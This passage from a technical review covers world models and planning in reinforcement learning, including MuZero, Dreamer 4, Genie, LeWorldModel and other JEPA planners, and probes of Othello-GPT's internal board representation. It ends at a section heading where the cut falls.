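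In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2021), Jessica Hamrick and colleagues separated the effects of three uses of planning in MuZero. The agent plans to improve the targets its policy learns from, to choose actions while gathering experience, and to choose actions in the final test. The researchers switched these uses on and off in Atari games, simulated control tasks, Go on a small board and other environments. Planning helped most during learning, both by improving the targets and by leading the agent to more useful experience. Shallow, simple searches did as well as elaborate ones except on the hardest reasoning problems.

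They also found that planning alone was not enough for strong generalisation. This is a problem for LeCun's argument about unfamiliar situations. The search relies on a model and value estimates learned from familiar situations, so both may be wrong when the agent needs them most. But the finding concerns models trained on one environment at a time, and a model trained on far more varied data might generalise better.

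MR.Q, an agent that Scott Fujimoto and colleagues described in 2025, trains its internal representations by predicting what will happen next, but never uses those predictions to plan or practise. It learns its policy from real experience alone. With the same settings on every benchmark, it was competitive with DreamerV3 and other general methods, although DreamerV3 remained ahead on Atari. So at least part of the advantage of model-based agents comes from training their representations to predict. As the first section explained, a gain of that kind does not support the middle claim.

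### Diamonds from recordings alone

Every agent discussed so far had to play the real game to improve. Dreamer 4, the agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), instead learned from 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play by paid contractors and did not enter the game until its final test. It saw only the screen and used a mouse and keyboard, like a person. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 actions, to find a diamond.

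Dreamer 4 replaces the recurrent model with a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. During training, the network first learns to predict video from earlier frames and actions. It then learns to imitate the players' actions and to predict the rewards for 20 tasks, such as making a particular tool. Finally, it practises inside its own predictions, which improves the policy and the value estimates while the predictive model stays fixed.

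Two precautions address problems described earlier. First, the part of the network that predicts video cannot receive information about the current task. Diamonds tend to appear in recordings labelled "mine a diamond", so a predictor given the goal might learn to predict success whatever the agent did. A log of cupboard openings can mislead in the same way if it omits why someone acted. Second, training penalises the policy for straying far from what the human players did, which makes it harder for the agent to exploit errors in the model, as the Doom controller had done.

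| Agent | Recorded play (hours) | Web video (hours) | Practice in the real game (hours) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | Diamonds, using simplified controls |
| VPT with practice | 2,500 | 270,000 | 194,000 | Diamonds |
| VPT without practice | 2,500 | 270,000 | 0 | Sticks in 53% of episodes |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,500 | 0 | 0 | Iron pickaxe in 29%, diamonds in 0.7% |

Hafner and colleagues ran 1,000 one-hour episodes, each in a new random world, and Dreamer 4 obtained a diamond in seven of them (0.7 per cent). With so few successes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.4 per cent. The earlier milestones are more informative. Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent. An imitation agent that started from Gemma 3, a vision-language model trained with much more data and computing power, made an iron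 pickaxe in 11 per cent.

The most useful comparison is between Dreamer 4 before and after its practice phase. Practice improved the success rate and how quickly the agent reached milestones, and across the agents the advantage was larger for harder milestones. Both versions had the same recordings, so extra data can't explain the improvement. Even before practice, Dreamer 4, which had learned to predict Minecraft video, did better than the imitator built on Gemma 3. In this experiment, then, learning to predict and practising in the predictions each had a separate benefit.

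This is close to the matched comparison needed to test the middle claim, but practice used extra computing power, and the agent faced no new kinds of goal. People also supplied much of the agent's direction. The 20 tasks and their rewards came from labels in the recordings, and a fixed list of prompts determined which task the agent attempted next during the test. In LeCun's blueprint, the configurator would have to choose the next task.

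The researchers tested the accuracy of the model itself by having a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as digging a pit or building a small wall, compared with five in the best earlier Minecraft model, a large version of Oasis. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis would fill in large structures that the player had never built. However, Dreamer 4's model could take account of only the last 9.6 seconds, and inventory items sometimes changed into something else. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview later extended to cover Dreamer 4, notes that the model is slower to run than its predecessors but accurate enough to train a policy without mixing in real experience.

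Another test bears on the strong claim that a general agent has to learn through physical action. The model trained on all the video but only some of the matching mouse and keyboard records. Its predictions of the effects of actions were then scored from 0, for a model with no action records, to 100, for a model with all of them. With 100 hours of records, it scored 85 on one measure of image accuracy and 100 on another. When it had action records only from the ordinary Minecraft landscape, it still scored 76 and 80 in two other regions that look very different. Most of its knowledge therefore came from watching, and a little information about actions was enough to make that knowledge usable. Minecraft has simple physics and a fixed set of controls, so learning about touch and force might require more hands-on data.

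Learning from recordings is attractive for robots, because a half-trained robot can break things or hurt people. But recordings of competent people contain few serious mistakes, so a model trained on them may be least reliable about the situations an agent most needs to avoid. Hafner and colleagues suggest correcting the model with small amounts of real experience.

### Generated worlds as training grounds

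Dreamer 4 learned a single game, whereas Google DeepMind's Genie models generate a new environment from a description or a picture, which would give an agent many different places to practise. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced Genie 2 as a source of playable worlds for training and testing agents, and according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*, the company has always presented it that way. Most of Genie 2's worlds lasted 10 to 20 seconds.

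Genie 3 extended this to a few minutes, at 24 frames per second. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, report that its worlds stay largely consistent for that long and that its visual memory reaches back as far as one minute. Trees beside a building, for example, stay the same after the viewer looks away and back. The model generates each frame from the description, the earlier frames and the user's actions, without an explicit three-dimensional map of the scene. Its consistency emerged from training.

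*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the next version of Genie on 27 October 2026, with sound, more advanced physics and more natural human movement. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that only selected testers could use it at first, but subscribers and developers now have access too. Genie 4 supports only around a minute of continuous interaction, less than Genie 3. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page warns that objects and visual details can drift, especially in longer sessions or when the user moves around a scene.

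One-minute sessions in a learned model could still be used for training, even though a minute is too short to find a diamond. DreamerV3 learned from rollouts of 16 steps, with a critic to estimate the rewards after that. Drift is a bigger problem, because if a cup sometimes disappears when the agent looks away, the agent may learn that remembering where it left things is pointless. The published session lengths don't show how often this happens.

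Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe giving goals to a version of SIMA, DeepMind's agent for following instructions in video games, in worlds generated by Genie 3. SIMA sent movement commands to Genie 3, which generated the consequences without any information about the goal. Their post shows that an agent can operate in a generated world but reports no success rates. In November 2025 DeepMind introduced SIMA 2, which uses a Gemini model to reason about what it sees. SIMA 2 followed instructions in Genie 3 worlds that were new to it. It also practised in generated worlds, where a Gemini model set tasks and scored its attempts. This reduces the need for people to supply rewards, but the agent's progress depends on how well the model scores it.

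Success inside a generated world is weak evidence of skill. The Doom controllers, for example, got nearly perfect scores in the model but failed in the game. A better test would be to train one agent in generated worlds and another without them, then compare the two in a game or building that neither has seen. Google DeepMind still lists training agents such as SIMA in Genie 4's worlds as a future application.

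In the company's robotics experiment with Genie 4, a Gemini model writes a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. This can produce a convincing video of a robot arm carrying out the plan. But a model that is given the intended outcome may show it happening whether or not the robot's movements would cause it, which is why Dreamer 4 was deliberately designed to keep the goal from its predictor. The simulation would be useful for training only if bad plans could fail in it.

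## Experiments on why accurate prediction can still produce bad plans

Dreamer trains a policy inside its model and then acts from that policy. An agent in the planning mode of LeCun's blueprint consults its model every time it acts, so it depends more on the connection between perception and planning. If the encoder drops something the planner needs, or represents it in a form the planner can't easily use, the agent immediately picks a bad action.

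LeWorldModel, a small planning agent from March 2026, learns on a single graphics processor in a few hours, so researchers can now study the connection between prediction and planning without much computing power. Several groups have since experimented on it to find out why its plans fail. Their simulated tasks are far simpler than tasks in a kitchen, but this lets them change one part of the agent and leave the rest alone.

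### How a JEPA learns and plans

LeWorldModel is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), meaning that it learns to predict future latent states instead of pixels. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained it on recordings of images and actions, with no rewards and no mention of any task. An encoder turns each image oₜ into a latent state zₜ of 192 numbers. A predictor takes zₜ and the action aₜ and outputs ẑₜ₊₁, its prediction of the next latent state. The two networks learn together, and training minimises

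L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ × SIGReg(Z)

The prediction term, ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖², is the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder produces from the next real image. Training on this term alone would favour an encoder that gives the same output for every image. Researchers call this problem, noted in the first section, collapse.

SIGReg discourages collapse by pushing the latent states in each batch, Z, towards a bell-shaped spread in every direction. Testing 192 dimensions at once is difficult, so the method projects the latent states onto 1,024 random lines and measures how far the values on each line depart from a bell curve. Identical latent states would land on a single point on each line and incur a large penalty. The penalty's weight, λ, is 0.1.

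To set a task, a person supplies a picture of the goal. The agent then plans as follows:

1. It encodes the current image and the goal image.
2. It draws several hundred action sequences at random.
3. It rolls each one out, feeding every predicted latent state back into the predictor.
4. It keeps the sequences whose final predicted latent state is closest to the goal's.
5. It draws new sequences that resemble the ones it kept, and repeats the process.
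6. It carries out the start of the best plan, takes a new image and plans again.

The agent scores each sequence of moves by ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖², the squared distance between the latent state it predicts after the plan's H steps and the latent state of the goal image. It searches for the sequence with the smallest distance using the cross-entropy method. Suppose a hand has to move 10 cm, and the agent first draws moves from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The 10% of moves that end closest to the goal will average about 8.5 cm, with a standard deviation of 1.7 cm. The agent draws its next moves from a bell curve with that average and standard deviation, and repeating this process soon brings the moves close to 10 cm.

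LeWorldModel did well on Push-T, a task in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. It beat an earlier JEPA that also learned from scratch, and it planned up to 48 times faster than a model built on a large pretrained vision network. A linear formula could recover the block's position from the latent state almost perfectly. But Maes and colleagues report that planning works only over short horizons. The planner uses the distance between two latent states as a measure of the effort needed to get from one to the other, but nothing in the training loss makes the two match.

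### Better prediction without better planning

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) used the term "objective mismatch" for the gap between what a world model learns to do and what an agent uses it for. They trained 1,000 models of a pole balanced on a cart and 2,400 of a simulated running animal. They scored each model by its likelihood, the probability it had assigned to what actually happened next, and by the reward an agent earned when planning with it. Agents tended to earn more reward with models that better predicted recordings of expert behaviour, but there was no clear trend when prediction was measured on data covering the whole range of possible situations.

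In another experiment, researchers took a pole-balancing model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its output layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. The resulting plans looked much like those from the original model except at one moment, when a small change in the model's predictions led to a very different command. This shows that a model with a good likelihood can still produce bad plans, but it doesn't show that ordinary training often produces such a model.

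Lambert and colleagues tried to fix this by giving more weight to training examples near the best route through the task. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best route in advance. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) surveyed later fixes in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and still considered how best to train a model for planning an open question.

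These studies concerned models that predict observations or physical states. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, asked whether the same problem affects a JEPA, which predicts latent states of its own making. They took released LeWorldModel checkpoints, trained them for five more passes through the data, and measured both prediction error and planning success after each pass. To express the error in physical units, they trained a separate decoder to read positions and angles from the latent states of real images, then applied it to the predicted ones. On Push-T they found:

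| Extra passes | Change in one-step error | Success on all tasks | Success where training data were sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | −32% | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| 3 | −38% | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| 5 | −40% | 94.7% | 87.5% |

One extra pass improved both prediction and planning, but further passes improved only prediction. Across the 15 later checkpoints (five passes in each of three training runs), the correlation between prediction error and planning success was −0.01. A ceiling on success doesn't explain this result, because the tasks in sparsely covered regions left plenty of room for improvement.

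However, the later checkpoints differ in error by only about 15 per cent, and with 50 tasks per evaluation a real gain of a few points could go unnoticed. The experiment is good evidence against using small differences in prediction loss to choose between models, but weaker evidence that accuracy doesn't matter. Prediction error changed more in TwoRoom, where a dot has to travel between two rooms through a door. The extra training cut it by 93 per cent, and planning success changed by −0.7 points, with an uncertainty of about four points either way.

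Cheung and He also found that many published differences between models may be noise. On a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, the same model succeeded in between 58 and 84 per cent of trials, depending only on the random numbers used in the evaluation. A study that evaluated two equally good models once each could easily report a large difference between them.

More accurate prediction also did not reliably improve flights in a drone experiment that didn't use a JEPA. In *Same World, Different Knowledge*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) flew a simulated quadrotor through 100 scenes with each of four predictors. The predictors' typical errors in position one second ahead ranged from 2.6 to 32.8 cm, yet each got the drone to its goal in 68 or 69 scenes. The crudest predictor gave the slowest flights, but the most accurate did not give the fastest. Accuracy probably made so little difference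 because the controller issued a new command 20 times a second, so it could correct most errors before they mattered.

### A distance that stops measuring progress

A reproduction of LeWorldModel reached 94 per cent of goals 25 steps away in TwoRoom, but only 26 per cent of goals 100 steps away. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) found that deteriorating predictions over long rollouts did not explain the drop. The planner looked at most 25 steps ahead, and even at 75 steps the error in the predicted latent state was only 19 per cent of the error from assuming that nothing would move.

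Singh then compared latent distance with true distance for 7,140 pairs of positions:

| True distance between positions | Average latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

As the dot's actual distance from its goal increases, latent distance rises quickly, levels off at about 80 units, and falls slightly beyond 120. On these averages, a dot that moved from 200 units away to 110 would appear to have moved further from its goal. The planner's failures fit this pattern. In 26 of 37 failed attempts, the dot finished further from the goal than it started.

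Singh doesn't identify the cause, but SIGReg, the guard against collapse, may be part of it. SIGReg pushes latent states towards a standard normal distribution in 192 dimensions, where two random points are about 19.6 apart (the square root of 2 × 192), which is close to the plateau in the table. The latent states effectively used 68 of the 192 dimensions in the checkpoint that failed, compared with about 19 in another checkpoint whose latent distances remained useful.

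The latent state still contained the dot's position. A linear formula could recover it to within about 2 units, in an arena where goals could be more than 100 units away. Singh therefore kept the encoder and predictor fixed and changed only the planner's cost. One replacement decodes both positions and measures the distance between them. Another is a small network that estimates how many steps separate two latent states, which it learned from how far apart frames were in the recordings. Success on goals 100 steps away was:

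| Planner's cost | Reproduced model | Original authors' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 88% | 70% |
| Learned number of steps | 98% | 34% |

In the reproduced model, the learned cost was a worse measure of physical distance than the decoded positions, but it produced better plans because it took account of the wall. For pairs of points the same distance apart, the learned cost was 24 per cent higher when the wall lay between them. Latent distance was 4 per cent lower for such pairs, which slightly favoured plans that sent the dot straight towards the wall.

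With the original weights, the learned cost did much worse. It had been trained on latent states of real images, but during planning it has to score predicted ones, and this model's predictions were less accurate. Its average error rose from about 10 frames to 18 on predicted states. Singh retrained it on both kinds, which nearly closed that gap, but planning success still reached only 34 per cent. The linear formula worked better with inaccurate latent states. Accurate prediction may therefore matter more when the planner has a cost that can use it.

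Across four checkpoints, the better latent distance tracked true distance, the higher the success rate on distant goals. Singh adds that less accurate predictors succeeded more often, but this is only roughly true. Of the three checkpoints with a measured prediction error, the least accurate did plan best, with 80 per cent success. But the most accurate reached 26 per cent, while the middle one, with more than three times its error, reached only 14 per cent.

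These results all come from one toy environment, with one training run per checkpoint and 50 tasks per test. The gains are far too large to be noise, but they may not carry over to more complex environments. Decoding positions also requires examples labelled with the true position, which are available in a simulator but usually not to a household robot. The learned cost needs only recordings, so it is the more promising fix, even though it was less reliable.

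### Planning at several timescales

H-JEPA (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), the model mentioned earlier for its results in mazes, takes a different approach to distant goals. It stacks several JEPAs and trains them together. Each has its own latent space and predicts twice as far ahead per step as the one below. A higher level's actions are learned summaries of several actions from the level below.

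Planning starts at the highest level, which searches for a short sequence of these summary actions that would bring its latent state close to the goal's. The first state it predicts along the way becomes a sub-goal for the next level down, which sets a sub-goal for the level below it in the same way. The lowest level outputs motor commands. A person crossing a house plans similarly, deciding first to go through the hall, then how to get round a chair, and then where to put each foot.

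In Visual AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze while controlling every joint. A single-level LeWorldModel succeeded 18 per cent of the time and a three-level H-JEPA 73 per cent, the figures given earlier. Success was 39 per cent with two levels, and adding a fourth level to the three lowered it to 63 per cent. The three-level planner also needed less computation than the single-level one.

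The robot's legs swing back and forth many times while its body moves slowly through the maze. A level that predicts far ahead can't predict the legs' positions, so it learns to discard them and keep the body's position. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by decoding the latent states at each level. Distance to the goal at the highest level therefore depends mostly on location, and a robot that reaches the right corner with its legs in the wrong pose still scores well.

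They tested two possible sources of the improvement separately. To test the timescales alone, they built a hierarchy whose levels all shared one latent space, as in an earlier design, HWM. With three levels, H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often as this version. To test the more abstract distance alone, they planned with only the lowest level but measured distance to the goal in a higher level's latent space. With the three-level model, this succeeded at most 22 per cent of the time, barely better than a single-level LeWorldModel. Neither change alone accounts for most of the gain, so the two seem to work best together.

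The advantage of separate latent spaces depends on the task. In a four-room navigation task, the hierarchy with a shared latent space did about as well as H-JEPA. On Push-T, two levels were at least as good as one, but three did badly however much computation the planner had, probably because of a shortage of training data. A three-level model needs long clips, and Push-T recordings are short, so it learned from only 58 per cent of the transitions available to the single-level model, and a four-level model learned from 14 per cent. Push-T also has no contrast like the one between swinging legs and a slowly moving body, so higher levels had little detail to discard.

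### Irrelevant detail that crowds out the task

Discarding whatever is hard to predict can also go wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained a JEPA on DROID, a set of robot-arm recordings in which the room, lighting and objects change from one recording to the next. Within a recording, the easiest thing to predict is that the room will stay the same. The encoder learned to represent the room but not the arm, which made it useless for planning. SIGReg didn't prevent this, because latent states that differ from room to room can still have a bell-shaped distribution.

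The fix was to train another network to infer the action that connected two successive latent states, which forces the encoder to keep information about whatever the robot controls. With this change, a single-level model's plans followed the human operator's path reasonably well, and adding a second level improved them. Zhang and colleagues compared these plans with recordings and did not run them on a robot.

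But a robot also has to ignore some moving things. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added up to eight moving look-alikes to three standard tasks, such as extra T-shaped blocks in Push-T. The look-alikes existed only in the images, so the task and the actions that solve it stayed the same. With eight look-alikes, existing models kept on average 42 per cent of the success rate they had without any. These models had trained on images with the same number of look-alikes, so unfamiliarity can't explain the loss, but nothing in their training had indicated which object mattered.

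Shen and colleagues' own model, ConfigWM, also receives a written description of the object that matters. Its encoder learns to map a cluttered image and this description to the latent state of an image showing only that object. With eight look-alikes present, ConfigWM kept 84 per cent of its success rate. In LeCun's blueprint, part of the configurator's job is to prepare perception for the task, so ConfigWM is a step towards building a configurator, although a person still writes the description.

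The comparison somewhat favours ConfigWM, because its encoder trained on matched pairs of cluttered and clean images. A more direct test of the description replaced it with a description of another object in the scene. Success fell from 68 per cent to 32 per cent, close to the 29 per cent achieved by an agent acting at random. An encoder that can focus on any object therefore depends on a description of the right one, and outside a laboratory the agent would often have to work out for itself which object matters.

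### Errors that build up over a rollout

Because each prediction in a rollout builds on the last, early errors can grow. Suppose each prediction adds a new error of 1 mm and multiplies the error it inherits by k. After n predictions, the total error is (kⁿ − 1)/(k − 1) mm. If k is 1.1, that is 16 mm after 10 predictions and more than a metre after 50. If k is 0.9, the error never exceeds 10 mm. Small errors tend to grow when a model predicts the motion of a pole balanced on end, and shrink when it predicts a ball settling in a bowl.

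In Singh's TwoRoom rollouts, prediction error rose from 7 per cent after one prediction to 9 per cent after five and 19 per cent after 15, as a share of the error from forecasting that nothing would move. This growth is far smaller than the explosion in error that people often blame for failed plans. TwoRoom is also forgiving, because a dot that is slightly out of place still responds to commands in almost the same way.

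The simplest fix for accumulated error is to plan again from a fresh observation after a few actions. Another is to change the training, because standard training gives the predictor the true history at every step, while a rollout makes it rely on its own predictions. *SkipWorld* (2026) describes a navigation model trained on its own predicted latent states, so that training includes recovering from its own errors. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) compares 100-step replays from three models. The two trained on longer rollouts looked better than the one in the style of LeWorldModel, but this was a visual comparison, not a measurement.

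What a model predicts also affects how quickly its errors accumulate. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a study of quadrotor control, found that errors accumulated more slowly when a model predicted latent states than when it predicted the drone's physical state directly. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), several such methods reduce the problem but none eliminates it. It proposes the more realistic aim of keeping errors within known limits over the length of a plan.

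### Conditions that differ from training

A model that works well on familiar images may fail when their appearance changes. In *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026) tested LeWorldModel on Push-T with seven kinds of image corruption, including blur, darkening and shifted colours. The success rate fell from 80 per cent to an average of 58.5 per cent.

Test-time adaptation is meant to correct the model while the agent is working. AdaJEPA updates the model on the last few observed transitions each time the agent replans. This raised success on corrupted Push-T to 62 per cent. The gain was small partly because an agent learns only about the actions it takes. For example, if a robot's model wrongly predicts that a cupboard door is stuck, the robot won't try the door and so won't get the evidence that would correct the prediction.

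Mete and colleagues therefore added a second term to the update, which adjusts the model so that its predicted rollouts end closer to the goal. The agent then explores more, and its plans either work or give the model a useful correction when they fail. Success on corrupted Push-T rose to 68.5 per cent. Across eight comparisons involving three world models, the average gain was 13.5 points, compared with 6.9 for AdaJEPA. In TwoRoom, however, both methods made the agent slightly worse, and Mete and colleagues could not explain why.

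The improvement may also have little to do with corrupted images. The same method raised success on ordinary Push-T from 80 to 92 per cent, a larger gain than under corruption. It seems to correct general weaknesses in the model as well as, or instead of, adapting to new conditions.

Min and colleagues tested a different kind of change, using a drone. They trained their predictors with exact figures for the drone's mass and thrust, but a real drone's figures are only estimates. They then made the supplied mass 10 per cent too high and the thrust 10 per cent too low, without changing the drone. With one predictor, the number of successful scenes fell from 69 to 8. Reversing the two errors gave 18 successes, even though the typical prediction errors were larger. After they retrained the predictor with deliberately inaccurate figures, the drone succeeded in 65 scenes with the first pair of errors.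 This retraining works well for a quantity that engineers know will be uncertain, but it doesn't help with changes that nobody anticipated.

### Planners that find the model's mistakes

The Doom controllers described earlier learned to exploit errors in a dreamed game. A planner can also exploit its model's errors within a single decision. Suppose plan A would end with an error of 20 and plan B with 24, and the model underestimates both by 5, predicting 15 and 19. The planner still correctly chooses A. But if a longer search finds plan C, with a true error of 26 and a predicted error of 9, the planner will choose C. The more plans it examines, the more likely it is to find one that the model badly misjudges.

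*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether lowering a plan's predicted cost improves its results, using a three-level H-JEPA on AntMaze. H-JEPA's planner starts with random actions and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the predicted cost. The researchers stopped it after different numbers of adjustments, ran the resulting plans from the same simulated situations, and recorded how far the robot ended up from its sub-goal. The first 10 adjustments reduced the actual error from 25.3 to 23.0. The error was 22.8 after 30 adjustments and 23.4 after 90, even though the predicted error kept falling.

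They then gave the model sets of eight plans and asked how well it could tell them apart:

| Source of the plans | Correlation between predicted and actual ranking | How often the model chose the best plan | Actual error of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long search by adjustment | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 |
| Recordings from similar situations | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 |
| A network trained to propose plans | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 |

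A random choice would find the best plan 12.5 per cent of the time. The model ranked ordinary plans fairly well, but it was no better than chance at ranking plans that a search had already tuned to the model's errors. Recorded plans were the easiest to rank, but many led somewhere other than the goal, so the best proposals came from the network that had learned to suggest actions for a given goal.

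CriticJEPA uses the world model mainly to choose between plans. A network at each level proposes plans, the planner briefly adjusts them while keeping them close to the originals, and the unchanged world model picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. On AntMaze, success rose from 68 to 89 per cent with 26 times less computation. In *WARP-JEPA*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried a similar design on 30 H-JEPA models and improved success by up to 33 percentage points. Their results on Push-T show particularly clearly that predicted cost can mislead. Plans from a long search had a predicted cost of 17 and succeeded in 42 per cent of attempts, but plans from their proposal network had a predicted cost of 74 and succeeded in 48 per cent.

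Better planners couldn't make up for a poorly trained model. On Push-T, CriticJEPA raised the two-level model from 43 to 57 per cent, but the three-level model, which was trained on too little data, started at 9 and reached only 23 per cent.

One comparison in CriticJEPA bears on the claim that a general agent must consult a separate predictor. On AntMaze, carrying out a single proposal at each level, without comparing alternatives, gave 45 per cent success. Using the world model to choose among a few hundred proposals raised this to 79 per cent. On the cube and four-room tasks, comparing predicted outcomes was unnecessary because the proposal network's single proposals succeeded every time. The model still turned high-level proposals into sub-goals in all of these tests, so none of the agents worked entirely without it.

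Overoptimistic predictions hurt H-JEPA's planner but helped Mete and colleagues' agents, probably because those agents revised their model after every action and soon corrected such errors. A frozen model can keep misleading the planner in the same way.

### Evaluating a world model by its decisions

If prediction error is a poor guide to planning, researchers need other tests. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed how recent papers evaluate world models. They found that many papers support claims about decisions with evidence about something else, such as how realistic a generated video looks. They accept realism as the right test for a video generator, but they would test a model meant to guide actions on whether it can predict the task-relevant results of taking certain actions from a given history.

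They arrange the evidence in eight levels, from whether predictions look plausible to whether an agent can use the model to learn a better policy. The middle levels test whether predictions respond correctly to altered actions, whether rollouts remain sensible when a policy acts on the model's own output, and whether the model ranks policies in the right order. A robot company could use a ranking test to decide which of two controllers to install, even if the model's predicted images were blurry.

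Yu and colleagues also want researchers to report how far a planner can exploit a model's mistakes. CriticJEPA's experiment shows why an average error isn't enough. The model underestimated the final error by only 1.9 on average for recorded actions, but by 17.4 for plans from a long search, so a test using recordings alone would have missed almost all of the problem.

### Information in a form the planner cannot use

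Several of these agents already had the information they needed. Singh could read the dot's position from the latent state, even though distances between latent states sent the planner the wrong way. H-JEPA computes its second-level latent state entirely from the first, so the second can't contain new information, but just measuring distance at the second level improved planning in AntMaze. The model that failed to rank the results of a long search could rank plans from other sources. In each case, researchers improved the agent by changing how it used a representation, without adding knowledge about the world.

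This explanation doesn't cover every failure. With eight look-alikes on the screen, linear formulas could no longer recover much about the relevant object from ordinary models' latent states. The JEPA trained on DROID recordings had lost track of the arm altogether, and the three-level Push-T model had too little training data. Changing the planner's cost function would not have fixed any of these problems. An engineer whose robot plans badly can start by trying to decode the relevant facts from its latent state, and can then check the planner or its cost function if the facts are there, or the encoder or its training data if they aren't.

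The results also bear on the argument that perception, the model and the planner have to be built or trained together. Singh raised success from 26 to 98 per cent with an encoder and predictor that had never trained alongside the new cost, so joint training wasn't necessary in that case. But the same method reached only 34 per cent on the original weights, where the predictions being scored were less accurate. Separately trained parts can work together if each can handle the others' outputs, but parts that are good individually may still fail to do this.

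## Studies of whether models trained without a separate world model contain one

Most AI systems, including language models, have no separately built predictor like those in DreamerV3 and LeWorldModel. If the weak claim is right, any that are general agents must still carry information about how their world responds to actions. Richens and colleagues' theorem gives a way to extract that information from an agent's choices, but only if the agent can handle a great many unusual goals. To examine an existing network, researchers usually look inside it or test whether its outputs are consistent with a single underlying world.

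Researchers look for a world model in a network by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the network's internal activity. Suppose a network has processed a story in which someone puts a cup in the left cupboard. If a probe can predict the cup's location from the activity, and can do the same for new stories, the activity contains that information. However, a powerful probe may compute the location from traces of the text, so researchers keep probes small and try them on an untrained network for comparison. The network also may not use the information. To test this, researchers change the activity until the probe's output is "right cupboard", then check whether the network's output changes to match.

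Behavioural tests need no access to a model's internals, but an easy test can be very misleading. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will choose a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, without keeping any record of the board. They therefore test continuations longer than a single move. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, the model should allow at least one continuation after one sequence and reject it after the other.

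### The board inside Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT network on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game as a sequence of the squares played, and never saw a board or the rules. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. Another network, trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of 0.02 per cent, so memorisation doesn't explain the result.

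At the best layer, a probe of Othello-GPT's activity classified squares as empty, black or white with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then edited the activity so that the probe reported a different state for one square. On average, the network's predictions differed from the legal moves on the altered board by 2.68 moves without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce. Othello-GPT therefore contained a representation of the board and used it to choose moves.

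Linear probes, which can only add up weighted signals, got more than 20 per cent of the squares on the Othello board wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the same signal means black on one turn and white on the next. Linear probes worked once researchers looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The first probes had failed because they assumed the wrong format, so a probe that finds nothing may have missed information the network holds.

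The main criticism of Othello-GPT is that it learned a patchwork of local rules. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis by jylin04 and colleagues, who described an Othello network's computations as "bags of heuristics". A patchwork would have separate rules for particular squares and patterns, whereas a person who understands the game applies one rule for flipping discs anywhere on the board. The editing experiment can't distinguish the two, even on impossible boards, because a board can be impossible as a whole while every line on it resembles lines from training.

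Vafa and colleagues tested whether such networks rely on the board when they learn something new. They gave each board an arbitrary label, trained networks on a few examples, and checked whether different games that reached the same board received the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70, and an untrained one scored 0.71. The Othello-trained transformer was worse at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.62 against 0.84. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one.

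A network that only had to find legal moves was not rewarded for keeping more information about the board than that required. The failure is still important for the weak claim, because a general agent has to use what it has learned for new goals. A network that acts in pursuit of a goal would provide better support for the claim.

### Planning in an agent built without a model

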